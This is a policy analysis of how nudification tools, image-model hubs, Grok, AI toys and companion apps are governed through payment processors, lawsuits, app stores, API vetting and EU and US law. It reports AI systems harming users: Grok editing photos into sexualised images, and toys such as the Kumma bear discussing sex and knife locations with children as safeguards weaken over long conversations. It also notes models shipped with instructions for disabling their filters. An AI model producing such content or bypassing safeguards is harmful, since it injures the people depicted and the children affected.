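The services don't have to train their own image models. San Francisco's city attorney said in a 2024 court complaint that the sites used open-source models. Earlier releases and versions fine-tuned for pornography continue to circulate after developers add safeguards to a new release, according to the complaint, which KQED quotes.

*Monet* (Wang, Xu and Lin, 2026) measured how widely such models circulate by counting text-to-image models whose makers advertised them for a use that at least one of seven large hubs prohibits or restricts. The researchers searched eight hubs for 99 terms taken from the hubs' rules and found 42,906 candidates. GPT-5 read each model's title, tags, description and sample pictures, and classified 28,948 as text-to-image models and 23,947 of those as advertised for a prohibited or restricted use. Two people checked 500 random models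 at each step and agreed with GPT-5 about 90% of the time.

Most of these models have little to do with nudification. About 76% are advertised as producing sexual or nude content, and 38% infringe intellectual property, for example by copying a cartoon character. Only 935, or 3.9%, are advertised as producing the likeness of real people. The study also left out models that only edit existing pictures, which is what a nudification service does. It is therefore better evidence of how image models stay available despite moderation than of how many nudification tools exist.

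Nearly all the models (22,806) are LoRAs, small add-on files that change what a larger model generates. Only 1,141 are complete models. Of these, 45 include a standard filter for harmful images, and eight of those 45 come with instructions for turning it off.

Wang and colleagues found that 9,760 of the 23,947 models (40.76%) were copies from another hub. But 8,318 of those copies were on a single archive site, which preserves models from elsewhere and publishes no content rules. Without the archive, the share of copies falls to about 9%. They also counted each copy and each version separately, so the number of distinct models is well below 23,947.

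The archive keeps models available after other hubs remove them. Of its 8,318 models, 997 (12%) had disappeared from Civitai, the largest hub in the study. On 23 April 2025, Civitai tightened its rules. The next day, the archive gained almost half of the models that the study dates to that month. Wang and colleagues call this a mass migration, but the archive copies other sites' models, so a few archivists may have made the copies rather than the original uploaders. New uploads to Civitai barely changed, from 451 in April to 446 in May.

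Much of the archive depends on Hugging Face. The archive often links to model files stored elsewhere, and 2,099 of its models link to files on Hugging Face. Just 424 accounts uploaded those files. The description is missing or empty in four-fifths of the repositories that hold them, so users who might report a harmful model have little information about what it does. Wang and colleagues suggest that hubs share digital fingerprints of the files they remove. Another hub could then recognise an identical copy even if it had no description, though an uploader could change the file slightly to avoid a match.

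Removing every specialised model would still leave the general base models they were built on, which can also make harmful pictures. Wang and colleagues tested 170 of the advertised models and 18 of their base models, using another AI model to score the pictures for harmfulness from 1 to 5. The specialised models averaged 3.42 on requests that matched their advertised purpose, and the base models averaged 3.07 across all requests. The two averages cover different requests, so they are only roughly comparable.

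### Civitai and the card processors

Civitai lets people download models, but it also sells memberships and a currency that users spend to generate images on its servers. These sales need card payments, which Stripe once processed even though it refused to serve the adult industry, according to 404 Media's *Stripe Forbids Sex Work, But Profits From Non-Consensual Porn*.

Civitai introduced the April 2025 rules in response to pressure from payment processors. It banned several kinds of sexual content, stopped creators from earning money on content that showed real people, and made that content harder to find, as 404 Media's *Payment Processors Force AI Site Civitai to Remove Incest and Diapers* reported. The changes didn't satisfy its card processor, and on 20 May Civitai announced that card payments would stop three days later. The processor left a day early without warning, according to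 an update to Civitai's *Credit Card Payments Pausing May 23, 2025* (2025).

Within days, Civitai banned all models designed to reproduce real people. It told users it had to make the change to continue talks with specialist payment companies, according to 404 Media's *Civitai Ban of Real People Content Deals Major Blow*. It also cited new laws in the United States and Europe, so pressure from payment processors may not fully explain the ban. But Civitai had gone from hiding these models to banning them in about a month, without a court order.

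404 Media's *Hugging Face Is Hosting 5,000 Nonconsensual AI Models of Real People* found that users had organised to save the banned models and uploaded more than 5,000 of them to Hugging Face. Wang and colleagues later counted only 621 models of any prohibited kind there. Either Hugging Face had removed most of the re-uploads by then, or their search, which relied on descriptions, missed them. If it missed them, the figure of 935 real-person models is far too low.

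Other users moved their models to a rival hub. By July 2025, payment processors had pressured that hub too, and it announced restrictions on adult content and real celebrities, according to 404 Media (2025). Card processors can put the same pressure on each hub that models move to, as long as that hub needs to take cards.

In October 2025, Civitai announced that a separate site with milder content would accept cards, while the main site would remain "freedom-first" (Civitai, 2025). It published no revenue figures with these announcements, so outsiders can't tell how much the dispute cost it.

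Some model makers also earn money directly, which gives payment companies another way to reach them. Wang and colleagues found one group of 668 models whose makers took paid requests and displayed 914 finished commissions. Many other makers linked to membership sites where they sold images or better versions of their models.

### Suing the operators

In August 2024, San Francisco's city attorney, David Chiu, sued the operators of 16 nudification websites. Fortune (2024) reported that they were based in Estonia, Serbia, the United Kingdom and elsewhere. Victims had found it almost impossible to sue because they couldn't tell which site had made an image. Chiu's deputy explained in the Los Angeles Times article *AI-powered deepfake nude websites are targeted by San Francisco city attorney's lawsuit* (2024) that the images carry no marks identifying the site. The city could sue on the public's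 behalf without linking each image to a defendant.

By 2 June 2025, ten of the most-visited sites were offline or unavailable in California, according to the San Francisco City Attorney's Office (2025). One company had agreed to pay $100,000 and never to run such a site again. Some domain registrars and registries had also cooperated, so the city could act against sites without first bringing their owners to court.

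Progress then slowed. In February 2026, Chiu told Mantzarlis that 11 sites had closed, "at least in California", one more than eight months earlier. The city had served legal papers on eight defendants, and two had settled. The city expected default judgments, which courts grant when defendants don't respond, against at least three others. A default judgment may help persuade a registrar to act, but it doesn't make a defendant with assets abroad pay. A site that blocks Californians can also still serve everyone else.

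Users are often easier to find than operators. In 2024, a Spanish juvenile court sentenced 15 schoolchildren to a year of probation over fake nudes of their classmates. Fortune reported that the tool they had used was still online after the sentence. Punishing users may deter other children in the same town, but it has almost no effect on the operator.

American prosecutors have also seized domain names. In June 2026, the US Justice Department took over sites that published fake nudes of famous women, according to TechSpot's *Justice Department seizes websites that published deepfake nudes of famous women* (2026). In September, the Manhattan District Attorney's Office seized 12 domains used to sell such images of 1,200 people (*Manhattan D.A.’s Office Seizes Domains Of 12 Illegal Websites*, 2026). These sites distributed finished pictures, so seizing them helps the people in those pictures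 but doesn't remove the tools that make new ones.

### Hosting, sign-in and advertising

Anonymous operators still depend on ordinary internet services. In July 2025, Lakatos and Mantzarlis examined 85 nudification sites for Indicator, a publication that investigates online deception. Based on the sites' code, Amazon or Cloudflare appeared to provide hosting or content delivery for 62 of them. Visitors could sign in to 53 of the 85 sites with a Google account. Some sites took card payments through companies such as PayPal and Coinbase, either directly or through an intermediary.

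These suppliers differ in how easily a site could replace them. A site that lost Google's sign-in button could ask visitors for an email address and password instead. Finding a new host would be more trouble, but there are many. Card payments are probably the hardest to replace, as they were for illegal pharmacies, though a site can disguise what it sells by hiding behind an intermediary. The first few images are often free (Köver, 2026, *Wie die EU sexualisierte Deepfakes eindämmen will*), so losing card payments wouldn't protect anyone until the operator ran short of money.

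Publicity about the companies that supply nudification sites has done little to reduce the sites' reliance on them. Late in 2025, five of ten leading sites used Cloudflare and six offered Google sign-in (Indicator, 2025). *The EU's ban on AI nudifiers starts today* (Mantzarlis, 2026) reported that the largest sites still relied on both companies a year later.

In June 2025, Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, sued in Hong Kong to stop a company from advertising nudification apps on its platforms. But Indicator found at least 9,156 ads on Meta's platforms for 11 nudification tools that had run since 10 September, and more than 25,000 over the year. A suit against one company doesn't bind the others, and an advertiser can open a new account much faster than Meta can bring a case. Meta approves ads before they run, so better screening would reach more of these advertisers than suing them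 one at a time.

### Apps that passed review

Apple's and Google's reviewers are supposed to reject apps that make nonconsensual sexual images. In April 2026, the Tech Transparency Project, the research arm of an American non-profit, reported that simple searches in both stores still found such apps. The companies also ran advertisements for similar ones, according to Bloomberg Law's *Apple, Google Offer ‘Nudify’ Apps Despite Policies Against Them* (2026). About 40% of the results for relevant searches were apps that could make a woman appear nude, and some were rated suitable for children as young as four, according to Gadget Review's *How Apple and Google Are Profiting From Non-Consensual AI Abuse Apps*.

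The 40% figure covers only searches for this type of app, so it doesn't measure how often app review fails in general. The apps weren't well hidden, since the stores' own search engines could match them to the request. A reviewer may see only a general photo editor because the model runs on the maker's server, but Apple and Google could run the researchers' searches and test the apps they return.

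In May 2026, a coalition of 55 American groups asked state attorneys general to take legal action against Apple and Google, according to EPIC (2026), a privacy organisation in the coalition. In July, Chiu sent both companies cease-and-desist letters demanding that Apple remove eight apps from its store and Google remove five, according to TechSpot's *San Francisco warns Apple and Google to stop profiting* (2026). The companies host the apps, process payments and keep a share, so Chiu could treat them as participants in the sales.

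Letters like these avoid the main weakness of San Francisco's earlier lawsuit because the city doesn't have to find 13 app makers. Apple and Google are both based in California and can remove an app worldwide. But unless the companies also search for similar apps, a maker can resubmit the same app under another name.

### Laws against the images and the tools

The US Take It Down Act, which became law in May 2025, makes it a crime to publish intimate images of people without their consent, including images made with AI. Since May 2026, it has also required platforms to remove such an image within 48 hours of a valid request. This gives victims a remedy even when nobody can identify the uploader. But the removal duty applies to copies on public platforms, so it does little for a girl whose classmates share a picture in a private chat.

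The Act targets people who publish the images, and the services that generate them continued to operate. In the two weeks after it passed, Indicator found ten nudification services still using mainstream technology platforms. The platforms' removal duties began a year later, so this finding doesn't show whether those duties work.

The European Union has gone further and banned the tools. Since 2 December 2026, nobody may sell, put into service or use an AI system in the EU to make sexual images of identifiable people without their explicit consent. Providers of image tools must also build in safeguards against such use, according to *EU ban on AI nudification apps takes effect* (Stanciuc, 2026). The maximum fine is €35 million or 7% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. The European Parliament approved the rules in June by 423 votes to 57.

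On the morning the ban took effect, Mantzarlis could still open nine of the ten most-visited nudification sites in Germany and Italy. The sites mostly asked users to tick a box confirming consent. One day is too soon to judge the ban, since national authorities and the EU's AI Office have yet to use their powers and the guidelines are still in draft.

Checking whether a site complies is also difficult. Investigators can't upload a stranger's photo without doing what the law forbids, so Indicator used a realistic AI-generated picture of a person who doesn't exist. None of the ten sites it tested rejected the picture because of its content, and six produced a nude image for free. The test shows their filters are permissive, but a site could claim it would have refused a real woman's photo. Indicator proposes that regulators either inspect how the sites process uploads or run legally protected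 tests with real photos that people donate for the purpose.

Fines do little to deter operators who can't be made to pay them, so the EU also put pressure on intermediaries. On the day the ban began, it sent formal questions to Google Play, Apple's App Store, Google Search and Meta about how these apps reach users, according to the European Commission's *EU ban on AI ‘nudification' apps starts to apply*. All four are easy to identify, and their owners can pay fines. In December 2025, the British government announced plans for its own ban on nudification tools, and its regulators will have the same trouble with operators abroad.

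The ban may also raise questions about model developers, since the sites can send uploads to openly available models. At least two of the sites that Mantzarlis examined sent photos to a model they labelled as Qwen, which the Chinese company Alibaba publishes as open weights. Resellers' labels are sometimes false, so this doesn't prove which model the sites used. If the label is right, Alibaba can't withdraw the copy they used.

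### Whether traffic fell

The published figures are hard to compare, but they don't show a lasting fall in visits to the main sites. Visits should have fallen if enforcement had greatly reduced the trade. Fortune (2023) reports the earliest figure, from the network-analysis company Graphika.

| Period | What the source counted | Total |
|---|---|---|
| September 2023 | People who visited "undressing" websites (Fortune) | 24 million |
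| January to June 2024 | Visits to the sites San Francisco was about to sue (Los Angeles Times) | Over 200 million, or about 33 million a month |
| October 2025 | Visits to ten leading sites (Indicator) | Over 10 million, up 4% in six months |
| October 2026 | Visits to the largest sites (Mantzarlis) | Over 38 million |

Each source counted a different set of sites, so the totals don't establish that traffic fell by two-thirds after San Francisco sued and then almost quadrupled. The totals also count visits, and one person can make many. Operators sometimes change domain names, so a site can seem to lose visitors who have followed it to a new address.

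The 4% rise is more informative because it compares the same ten sites over time. During those six months, Civitai lost its card processor and banned models of real people, San Francisco announced its first closures, Congress passed the Take It Down Act, and Meta sued the advertiser. None of this noticeably reduced total visits to the ten sites. However, Indicator chose sites that were still prominent at the end of the period, which excluded any that had closed. The whole market could therefore have shrunk while these ten sites grew.

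Some of the surviving services probably gained customers from their rivals. Visits to one well-known service's main address reached 1.98 million in October 2025, more than double its monthly average from the previous December to May. If that service was one of the ten, its gain of about a million visits was larger than the whole group's, so the other nine together must have lost visits. It is unclear from these figures whether enforcement or ordinary competition caused the shift.

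The sites received 6.3 million visits from the EU in October 2026, about a sixth of the worldwide total. Even if all those visits stopped, most of the business would remain unless the ban also led Google, Apple, Meta or Cloudflare to act worldwide.

### How quickly Grok changed

In January 2026, a large company caused the same harm. Elon Musk's xAI runs the chatbot Grok, which is built into the social network X. Around the New Year, X users began asking Grok to edit photos of women, and sometimes children, into sexualised images. Grok posted the results publicly, at a scale that drew protests from governments. On 9 January, X restricted Grok's image tools on the network to paying subscribers. On 14 January, it announced that Grok on X would no longer edit pictures of real people to show them in revealing clothing.

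These changes took about two weeks, whereas San Francisco was still trying to deliver legal papers to one defendant 18 months after it sued. Governments knew whom to contact about Grok, and X could lose users, advertisers and access to whole countries. xAI also ran the model on its own servers, so one change could affect every user at once.

Journalists who tested Grok in the weeks after the restrictions could still get some sexualised images of real people. Outsiders could at least repeat such tests on one well-known product and publish the results, which could damage xAI's reputation.

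Victims have had to wait much longer for the courts. In July 2026, a federal judge in California allowed women suing xAI over Grok's images to keep their names secret (Law360, *XAI Can't Unmask Jane Does In Deepfake Suit, Judge Says*). *Two firms take on AI-generated child sexual abuse material* (O'Brien, 2026) reported that two law firms were asking in August to lead a class action over AI-generated sexual images of children, which also involves Grok. Both cases were still at this early stage more than seven months after the images appeared. But if the plaintiffs win, they will have a defendant that they can find and that can pay.

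xAI met every condition of accountability and still released a tool that did this. Its size also made the harm worse, because Grok was already available to X's huge audience and published its pictures there, while a small nudification site has to attract each customer. Accountability made xAI change Grok quickly once the harm was public, but it hadn't made the company careful enough beforehand.

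## Toys and chat apps that rent a large company's model

xAI could change Grok within two weeks partly because it ran the model on its own servers. A developer that rents out a model through an API has similar power over the products that small companies build with it. The maker of a talking teddy bear, or of a companion app that plays the part of a friend or partner, may have no model of its own. When a child speaks to the bear, the toy sends the words over the internet, and the developer's servers produce the reply. The developer can monitor these exchanges and cut the toymaker off.

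### What the developer sees and controls

The developer decides who gets an account and can ask what a new customer plans to build. It also sets rules for customers; OpenAI, for example, forbids them to expose minors to sexual or violent content. A company that makes a product for younger users must also get parents' consent and follow child-privacy law, according to Creative Collaboration's *ChatGPT in children's toys* (2026).

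OpenAI uses software to scan its customers' traffic for harm to minors, and offers customers free moderation tools. But a model developer can see the text of a conversation without knowing who the user is. A description of bondage may be acceptable in an adult's chat but not from a toy, so monitoring works much better if the developer knows what each account is for. The vendor's standing instructions to the model may show this, for instance if they tell it to talk like a friendly bear.

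If a customer fine-tunes a model through the developer's API, the developer receives the training examples and keeps the altered weights. It can reject harmful examples, test the altered model and refuse to run it. Checking the examples isn't enough, because training on even harmless ones can make the model less likely to refuse harmful requests.

When OpenAI learns that a children's product breaks its rules, it warns or suspends the developer. A suspension also affects toys that families already own, because they depend on the same servers, whereas a supplement recall can't change the capsules already in people's homes.

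### The FoloToy case

FoloToy, a small company based in Singapore, sold a $99 teddy bear called Kumma through its own website. The bear used OpenAI's GPT-4o by default, but buyers could choose another model from an online menu. Murray, Cross and colleagues (2025) tested it in *Trouble in Toyland 2025* for the US PIRG Education Fund, a consumer group. They bought four AI toys, but one couldn't stay connected to the internet long enough to test.

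When Kumma ran on GPT-4o, it told the researchers where to find knives, pills, matches and plastic bags, sometimes while advising them to ask an adult. When it ran on a model from the French company Mistral, it explained step by step how to light a match. In conversations of ten minutes to an hour, the GPT-4o version described sexual practices in detail. It also brought up role-play between teachers and students, and between parents and children, without being asked.

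The researchers raised the subject of sex first, and they acknowledged that a child was unlikely to ask the same questions. The toys also gave different answers when asked the same question again. The tests therefore show what Kumma could do, but they don't measure how often a child would encounter it.

Conversation length made a large difference. In short exchanges, Kumma tended to give some information and then change the subject. OpenAI had acknowledged in August 2025 that its safeguards can become less reliable in long conversations. Another toy in the test, Miko 3, remembered at most a few prompts at a time, which made it less engaging but also left little room for a conversation to drift towards sex. Limiting a toy's memory is a simple safeguard that a small vendor can add without changing the model.

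Curio's Grok, a toy rocket unrelated to xAI's chatbot, refused most of the dangerous questions and kept to its limits in long conversations. Its privacy policy lists OpenAI among the companies that may receive a child's information, so it may have used an OpenAI model too. If it did, the toymakers' safeguards probably explain most of the difference between the rocket and the bear.

PIRG published its findings on 13 November 2025. OpenAI suspended FoloToy a day later, according to Ars Technica's *Chatbot-powered toys rebuked for discussing sexual, dangerous topics with kids*, and FoloToy stopped selling the bear. In a statement quoted in Fox Business' *Watchdog group warns AI teddy bear discusses sexually explicit content, dangerous activities*, OpenAI said it monitored and enforced its rules for every developer. But the timing suggests that the company acted because of PIRG's report rather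 than its own monitoring.

### The bear's return

FoloToy announced on 24 November that Kumma was going back on sale after what it called a full week of review and testing. The news agency AFP reported that FoloToy's website now listed the bear's chatbot as coming from Coze, a platform owned by the Chinese company ByteDance. FoloToy thus switched suppliers after the suspension, though its own website is the only evidence of who the new supplier is. Coze is also a large company's service, so ByteDance could now monitor the bear if it chose to.

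Switching was probably easy because Kumma already worked with several models. FoloToy says in *Building AI Toys for Families* that its toys don't rely on any single provider by default, and that it enforces its safety rules in its own cloud system. This design has the advantage of keeping the rules in place when the model changes. It also means that losing one supplier does the company little harm.

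It is unclear whether FoloToy ever completely lost access to OpenAI's models. When the bear returned, its menu offered two versions of GPT-5.1, a newer OpenAI model. In *OpenAI Restores GPT Access for Teddy Bear That Recommended Pills and Knives*, Landymore took this as a sign that the suspension was over. OpenAI later said it had not reversed the suspension, but didn't explain how its models appeared in the menu. FoloToy didn't answer questions about it.

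FoloToy was still advertising GPT-5.1 the following March, although OpenAI told PIRG that month that FoloToy remained suspended. Landymore, in *Children's Toys Are Shipping With Adult AI Inside Them*, suggests that FoloToy may have labelled the model falsely, used one of OpenAI's open-weight models, or opened an account under another name. It could also have bought access from a reseller, in which case OpenAI would have seen only the reseller's account. OpenAI could probably rule out some of these explanations by sending the toy distinctive phrases and searching its traffic for them.

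When PIRG's R.J. Cross retested the bear in December, it deflected the questions about kink and matches that it had answered before. Cross called this "kind of the bare minimum", while FoloToy presents the result as outside confirmation that its changes worked. Because Cross repeated the original questions, a company could pass by blocking only those topics. The retest also doesn't show how much of the improvement came from FoloToy's new rules and how much from replacing GPT-4o.

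### How developers vet toymakers

PIRG next tested how easily a toymaker could get access to a large company's model. It applied for developer accounts at OpenAI, Google, Meta, xAI and Anthropic under the name "PIRG AI Toy Inc.", according to Gadget Review's *20+ “Kids” Toys Actually Run on Adult-Grade ChatGPT*. Only Anthropic asked what the applicant wanted to build and whether it was for minors. The other four asked for little more than an email address, a credit card number and agreement to their terms. PIRG then used three of the platforms to build a chatbot that imitated a teddy bear, which took less than 15 minutes on each.

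PIRG's test, published in March 2026, covered only enrolment. A developer might still catch a bad toy through monitoring once children began to use it. An applicant could lie in response to Anthropic's question, but the question makes honest applicants think about the rules, and a false answer would give Anthropic a clear reason to close the account.

The companies also either set looser rules for toymakers than for their own chatbots or enforce them less. OpenAI doesn't allow children under 13 to use ChatGPT, but it lets several toymakers use its models in products for them. Google prohibits the use of its models in products for minors, yet PIRG found at least five toys whose sellers claimed to use Gemini. Those claims may be false, as some resellers' labels are, but Google could investigate five advertised products without special monitoring.

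Cross told Landymore that an AI company should at least have a list of everyone who says they want to make a product for children. The company could then buy the toys and test them itself. PIRG found more than 20 toys that appeared to use ChatGPT. The four in its 2025 test cost between $97 and $199 each, so at those prices 20 would cost OpenAI roughly $2,000 to $4,000, plus staff time. OpenAI also has much more information than PIRG, because it can see which accounts send it requests.

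Colleen Chien, a law professor at Berkeley, proposes a "vetted partner" scheme, in which customers would complete training or certification before they got access. Otherwise, Chien argues, customers are suspended only after the damage is done. OpenAI already works on safety with its "managed customers", who deal with its sales team. Small firms that sign up online with a credit card are less likely to get that attention. Vetting only firms that declare a children's product would avoid delaying everyone else, but it would give some toymakers a reason not to declare theirs.

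By January 2026, OpenAI prohibited licensees from disclosing without written permission that their products used its technology, although a separate policy let customers of its developer platform name the model. Cross objected that this secrecy makes it harder for outsiders to connect problems in different toys that share a model. If a toy bear fails because of a fault in GPT-4o, parents and regulators would want to know which other toys use the model.

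### Tests in 2026

Other AI toys had the same problem as Kumma. Common Sense Media (2026), a non-profit that rates media for families, tested three in January and judged 27% of their responses inappropriate for children, including some that involved self-harm.

In November 2026, PIRG tested seven chatbot toys. Two of them, a panda from GoLabs and a bunny from Alilo, discussed sex explicitly and explained where people keep dangerous objects at home, according to Daily Voice's *AI Toys Talk About Sexual Topics, Finding Knives In Holiday Safety Tests* (2026). The panda listed ten places to look for knives. As with Kumma a year earlier, the toys' filters became less reliable as conversations went on. PIRG chose different toys each year, so two failures out of seven don't show whether the market became safer.

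Alilo's bunny is the more troubling case, because PIRG had already criticised it in December 2025. OpenAI said at the time that it was investigating Alilo, including whether the company used its API. Apparently OpenAI couldn't immediately tell whether a toy already in the news ran on its service. Eleven months later the bunny still failed, whichever model it was using by then.

Amazon, Walmart and Macy's also acted after the November tests, withdrawing two of the tested toys, according to toynews-online.biz's *Cute Companions or Hidden Hazards?* (2026). A retailer can remove a toy without knowing which model it uses, so switching models doesn't get the toy back on the shelf. But Kumma's maker sold it directly to customers, so these stores couldn't withdraw it.

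### Companion apps

An app maker can reach customers without manufacturing anything, and can change models without changing how the product looks. Most evidence on companion apps is about well-known ones. Michael Robb reported in a presentation that 72% of 1,060 Americans aged 13 to 17 surveyed in spring 2025 had used an AI companion. The term covers characters on Meta's social networks as well as apps from small companies, so this percentage doesn't show how many teenagers use the small companies' apps.

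Age checks seem weak. The companion app Nomi requires users to be 18 under its terms, but Robb found no effective enforcement. *New report finds AI companion chatbots ‘failing the most basic tests’* describes a Common Sense Media assessment, which concluded that companion chatbots, including those on Character.AI and Replika, posed unacceptable risks to minors. The non-profit's founder said the apps are designed to create emotional dependency.

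These findings don't establish how reliably small companion apps respond to a suicidal user, or whether any upstream developer has enforced its rules against such an app. The apps' users can't easily find out either. A teenager who mentions self-harm may get a helpline number because the rented model was trained to give one or because the app maker added a filter that does, or may not get one at all.

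A model developer may also find companion apps harder to monitor than toys. If it knows that an account is used for a teddy bear, it can treat any sexual conversation as a violation. An app for adults may permit such conversations, so the developer has to rely on the app maker to keep children out. If the app only asks users to confirm that they are 18, the developer's records will show an adult product even when many of its users are 15.

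### When the vendor can go elsewhere

FoloToy was off sale for about ten days. The firm in the earlier worked example made $200,000 a year in profit and could buy a safeguard for $40,000. Ten days without sales would cost it about $5,500, or about $27,000 if they fell before Christmas and were worth five times as much. Avoiding such a short suspension wouldn't justify buying the safeguard, even if the developer caught every violation.

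FoloToy nevertheless tightened its rules, possibly because bad publicity could have lost it more than ten days of sales. Parents who read about the bear could avoid it no matter which model it used. Large brands have even more to lose. Mattel, which makes Barbie, signed a deal with OpenAI in 2025 but delayed its AI toy plans after an outcry, according to Combs (2025).

Developers could make suspensions last longer by telling one another which customers they had suspended and why. A suspended vendor could then expect questions from its next supplier, much as a software seller that lost its bank account had trouble finding another bank. But an honest company suspended by mistake would face the same questions from each new supplier, so the developers would need a way to correct mistakes.

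Even a complete list wouldn't stop a vendor from using an open-weight model. These models are several months behind the latest ones, but that hardly matters for a talking bear. If the vendor rents the model from an inference host, the host can still monitor its use, but nobody upstream can monitor a model that the vendor runs on its own server. American developers also have limited reach in China, where more than 1,500 AI toy companies operate, according to Murray and colleagues. OpenAI and Anthropic don't offer their APIs there, so these companies have to use other models or go through resellers.

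Running an open-weight model takes more work than using an API, so many small vendors will prefer the API. A toymaker that hasn't thought about how its product behaves in long conversations may fix the problem if its supplier asks about it before launch, but one that wants to avoid scrutiny can switch to another supplier or run an open-weight model.

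## What the law asks of small providers and of those who carry their products

A vendor that runs an open-weight model on its own server has no upstream developer watching its traffic, so if the product hurts someone, the outcome depends on the law. Suppose a four-person firm outside the European Union downloads Meta's Llama-3.1-8B, fine-tunes it on electricians' manuals, and sells it as a home-repair assistant through an online marketplace. The assistant tells a user that a circuit is safe to touch, and the user gets a serious electric shock.

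### State laws on frontier models

California, New York and Illinois have passed laws on the most powerful AI models, known as frontier models. All three laws apply to a "frontier developer", someone who has trained a model with more than $10^{26}$ computing operations. Most duties fall only on a "large frontier developer", one that also had revenue above $500 million in the previous year. Only a handful of models exceed the computing threshold today, according to Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems* (2026), which cites projections of about 30 by 2027 and more than 200 by 2030.

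The four-person firm is far below both thresholds. The laws count the computing power used for both the original training and any fine-tuning, but they cover only a person who has used that much computing power, so a firm that downloads a model doesn't take on the original developer's total. Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) confirms that New York's law doesn't cover companies that only use, license, host or build on other developers' models. It also seems not to cover someone who cheaply removes a frontier model's refusals, because another company trained the model.

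In the findings of its law SB 53, California's legislature said it wanted to track the most advanced systems "while avoiding burdening smaller companies behind the frontier" (AGORA, *California SB 53 September 2025*, 2025). It acknowledged that smaller companies' models may pose catastrophic risks in the future, and that the state may then need another law.

The $500 million figure came out of political bargaining. The bill had only a computing threshold until July 2025, when a committee added a revenue threshold of $100 million to protect smaller startups (California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, *SB 53*, 2025). To address opposition, legislators then raised the figure to $500 million and dropped a requirement for independent audits, according to the committee's later analysis of *SB 53*. New York replaced its computing-based definition of a large developer with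 California's revenue figure, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California*. It also exempted accredited universities doing research. Illinois adopted the same two thresholds in July 2026 but, unlike California, required annual independent audits, starting in 2028.

These laws wouldn't compensate the injured user even if a giant company had made the assistant. They govern what large developers must disclose about catastrophic risks, which they define as more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in property damage, from a single incident. They also give victims no right to sue for violations, so the user needs a separate law that determines who is liable.

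### The European rule on modified models

The EU's AI Act sets a lower threshold. It regulates general-purpose models, which can perform a wide range of tasks. As a guide, the European Commission counts a model as general-purpose if its training took more than $10^{23}$ operations and it can generate language, images or video. The model's provider must document it, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training material. The Act could in principle also cover firms that modify models, since fine-tuning can create a new model under its terms, but it doesn't specify when the fine-tuner becomes the provider.

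The European Commission (2025) addressed this gap in guidelines published that July. In its view, someone who modifies a model becomes a provider only if the change significantly affects the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. The indicative test is whether the modification took more than a third of the computing power used to train the original.

A common estimate of training computation is

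$$C \approx 6ND,$$

where $N$ is the number of parameters and $D$ the number of tokens in the training text. If the firm trains all the parameters of the same model, $N$ doesn't change, so it would need a third as much text as the original developer used. Meta trained Llama-3.1-8B on about 15 trillion tokens, and a third of that is 5 trillion. If the firm has 100,000 examples of 1,000 tokens each, it has 100 million tokens, or one fifty-thousandth of what would make it a provider.

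If a firm can't find or estimate the original model's figure, the threshold is a third of $10^{25}$ operations if the Act classes the original as a model with systemic risk, and a third of $10^{23}$ otherwise. The firm's fine-tuning takes about $5 \times 10^{18}$ operations, roughly 1/7,000 of the lower threshold.

The Commission acknowledges that few modifications may currently meet its computing-power test, which it describes as mainly forward-looking. It expects a modification that meets the test to change a model enough to justify new paperwork. But computing power is a poor measure of lost safeguards, since ordinary fine-tuning removed almost all of UltraMedical's refusals.

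Because the one-third threshold is only indicative, the European Commission could in theory treat removing the safeguards from a very powerful model as a significant change in systemic risk, however little computing power it took. The Commission's *General FAQ* suggests otherwise, saying that fine-tuners become providers only in exceptional circumstances, "specifically" when they pass the one-third threshold. The guidelines aren't binding, and the EU's Court of Justice could interpret the Act differently.

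A firm that did pass the threshold would have to document only its own changes and the data it added. If it were outside the EU, it would generally also have to appoint a representative there. The representative could matter most to an injured user, who would then have someone within reach of a European court. The four-person firm doesn't have to appoint one. It is probably the provider of an AI system, meaning the finished assistant, but home repair isn't among the uses the Act treats as high-risk. Its main obligation is to make sure users know they are talking to a machine. The marketplace doesn't become the model's provider either, because the Commission treats a company that uploads its model to another's repository as the provider.

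The Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments in force since 27 July 2026, gave companies more time to comply. Mayer Brown's *EU AI Act News* (2026) explains that the rules for high-risk uses such as recruitment now apply from December 2027, and those for AI safety components in regulated products from August 2028. The package also extended concessions for small and medium-sized firms to somewhat larger ones and banned nudification tools. None of the changes Mayer Brown lists affects the one-third test. In June, the EU's AI Office was still drafting guidance on substantial modifications to high-risk systems, according to CERRE's *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (2026).

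### Claims under the Product Liability Directive

Injured people, not regulators, enforce the EU's new Product Liability Directive. It applies to companies of any size, for products placed on the market from 9 December 2026. Claimants must prove that the product was defective and that the defect caused them damage, but not that the maker was careless. If the technology makes the defect or the causal link excessively difficult to prove, a court can presume it once the claimant has shown that it is likely.

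The directive expressly counts software as a product, whether customers download it or use it over the internet. Its preamble treats the provider of an AI system as a manufacturer, so the four-person firm counts as one and can't escape liability through its terms of sale. The damage the directive covers includes physical injury and medically recognised psychological harm.

The firm does have one promising defence, because the preamble also says that information isn't a product. In 2021, under the older directive, the Court of Justice held that wrong advice in a column didn't make an Austrian newspaper a defective product. The column had told readers to leave grated horseradish on the skin for hours instead of minutes. The firm could argue that its assistant also only gave bad advice. The user would answer that the software generated the advice, so the fault lies in how the product works.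 The user's argument seems stronger, since the EU deliberately included AI in the new directive, but no court has yet ruled on the question.

Under the directive, anyone who substantially modifies a product outside the original maker's control and then puts it on the market is liable as its manufacturer. Unless product-safety rules set a different test, a modification is substantial if it changes the product's performance, purpose or type in a way the original maker's risk assessment didn't foresee, and also creates a new hazard or increases the risk. Computing power isn't part of this test, so fine-tuning that uses far too little to matter under the AI Act can still make the fine-tuner liable. Modifiers can defend themselves by showing that the defect lies in a part they didn't affect, but this is hard to show for fine-tuning because it adjusts the same weights the model uses for everything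 else.

The directive exempts free and open-source software developed or supplied outside a commercial activity, so a hobbyist who gives away a fine-tuned model is generally not liable under it. A company that sells a product containing the hobbyist's model is liable for the model's defects. It is less clear whether a large developer acts commercially when it gives weights away to promote its other services. Some developers' licences also restrict use, so their models may not count as open-source.

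The four-person firm sells its product, so it can't use the exemption. But a judgment against a firm abroad may be worth little, so the directive also lists other parties the user can pursue.

| Party | When it is liable | In the example |
|---|---|---|
| Importer or authorised representative | The manufacturer is outside the EU | Probably neither exists, because customers download the assistant directly |
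| Fulfilment service, which stores, packs or ships goods | The EU has no importer or representative for the product | None, because a download needs no warehouse |
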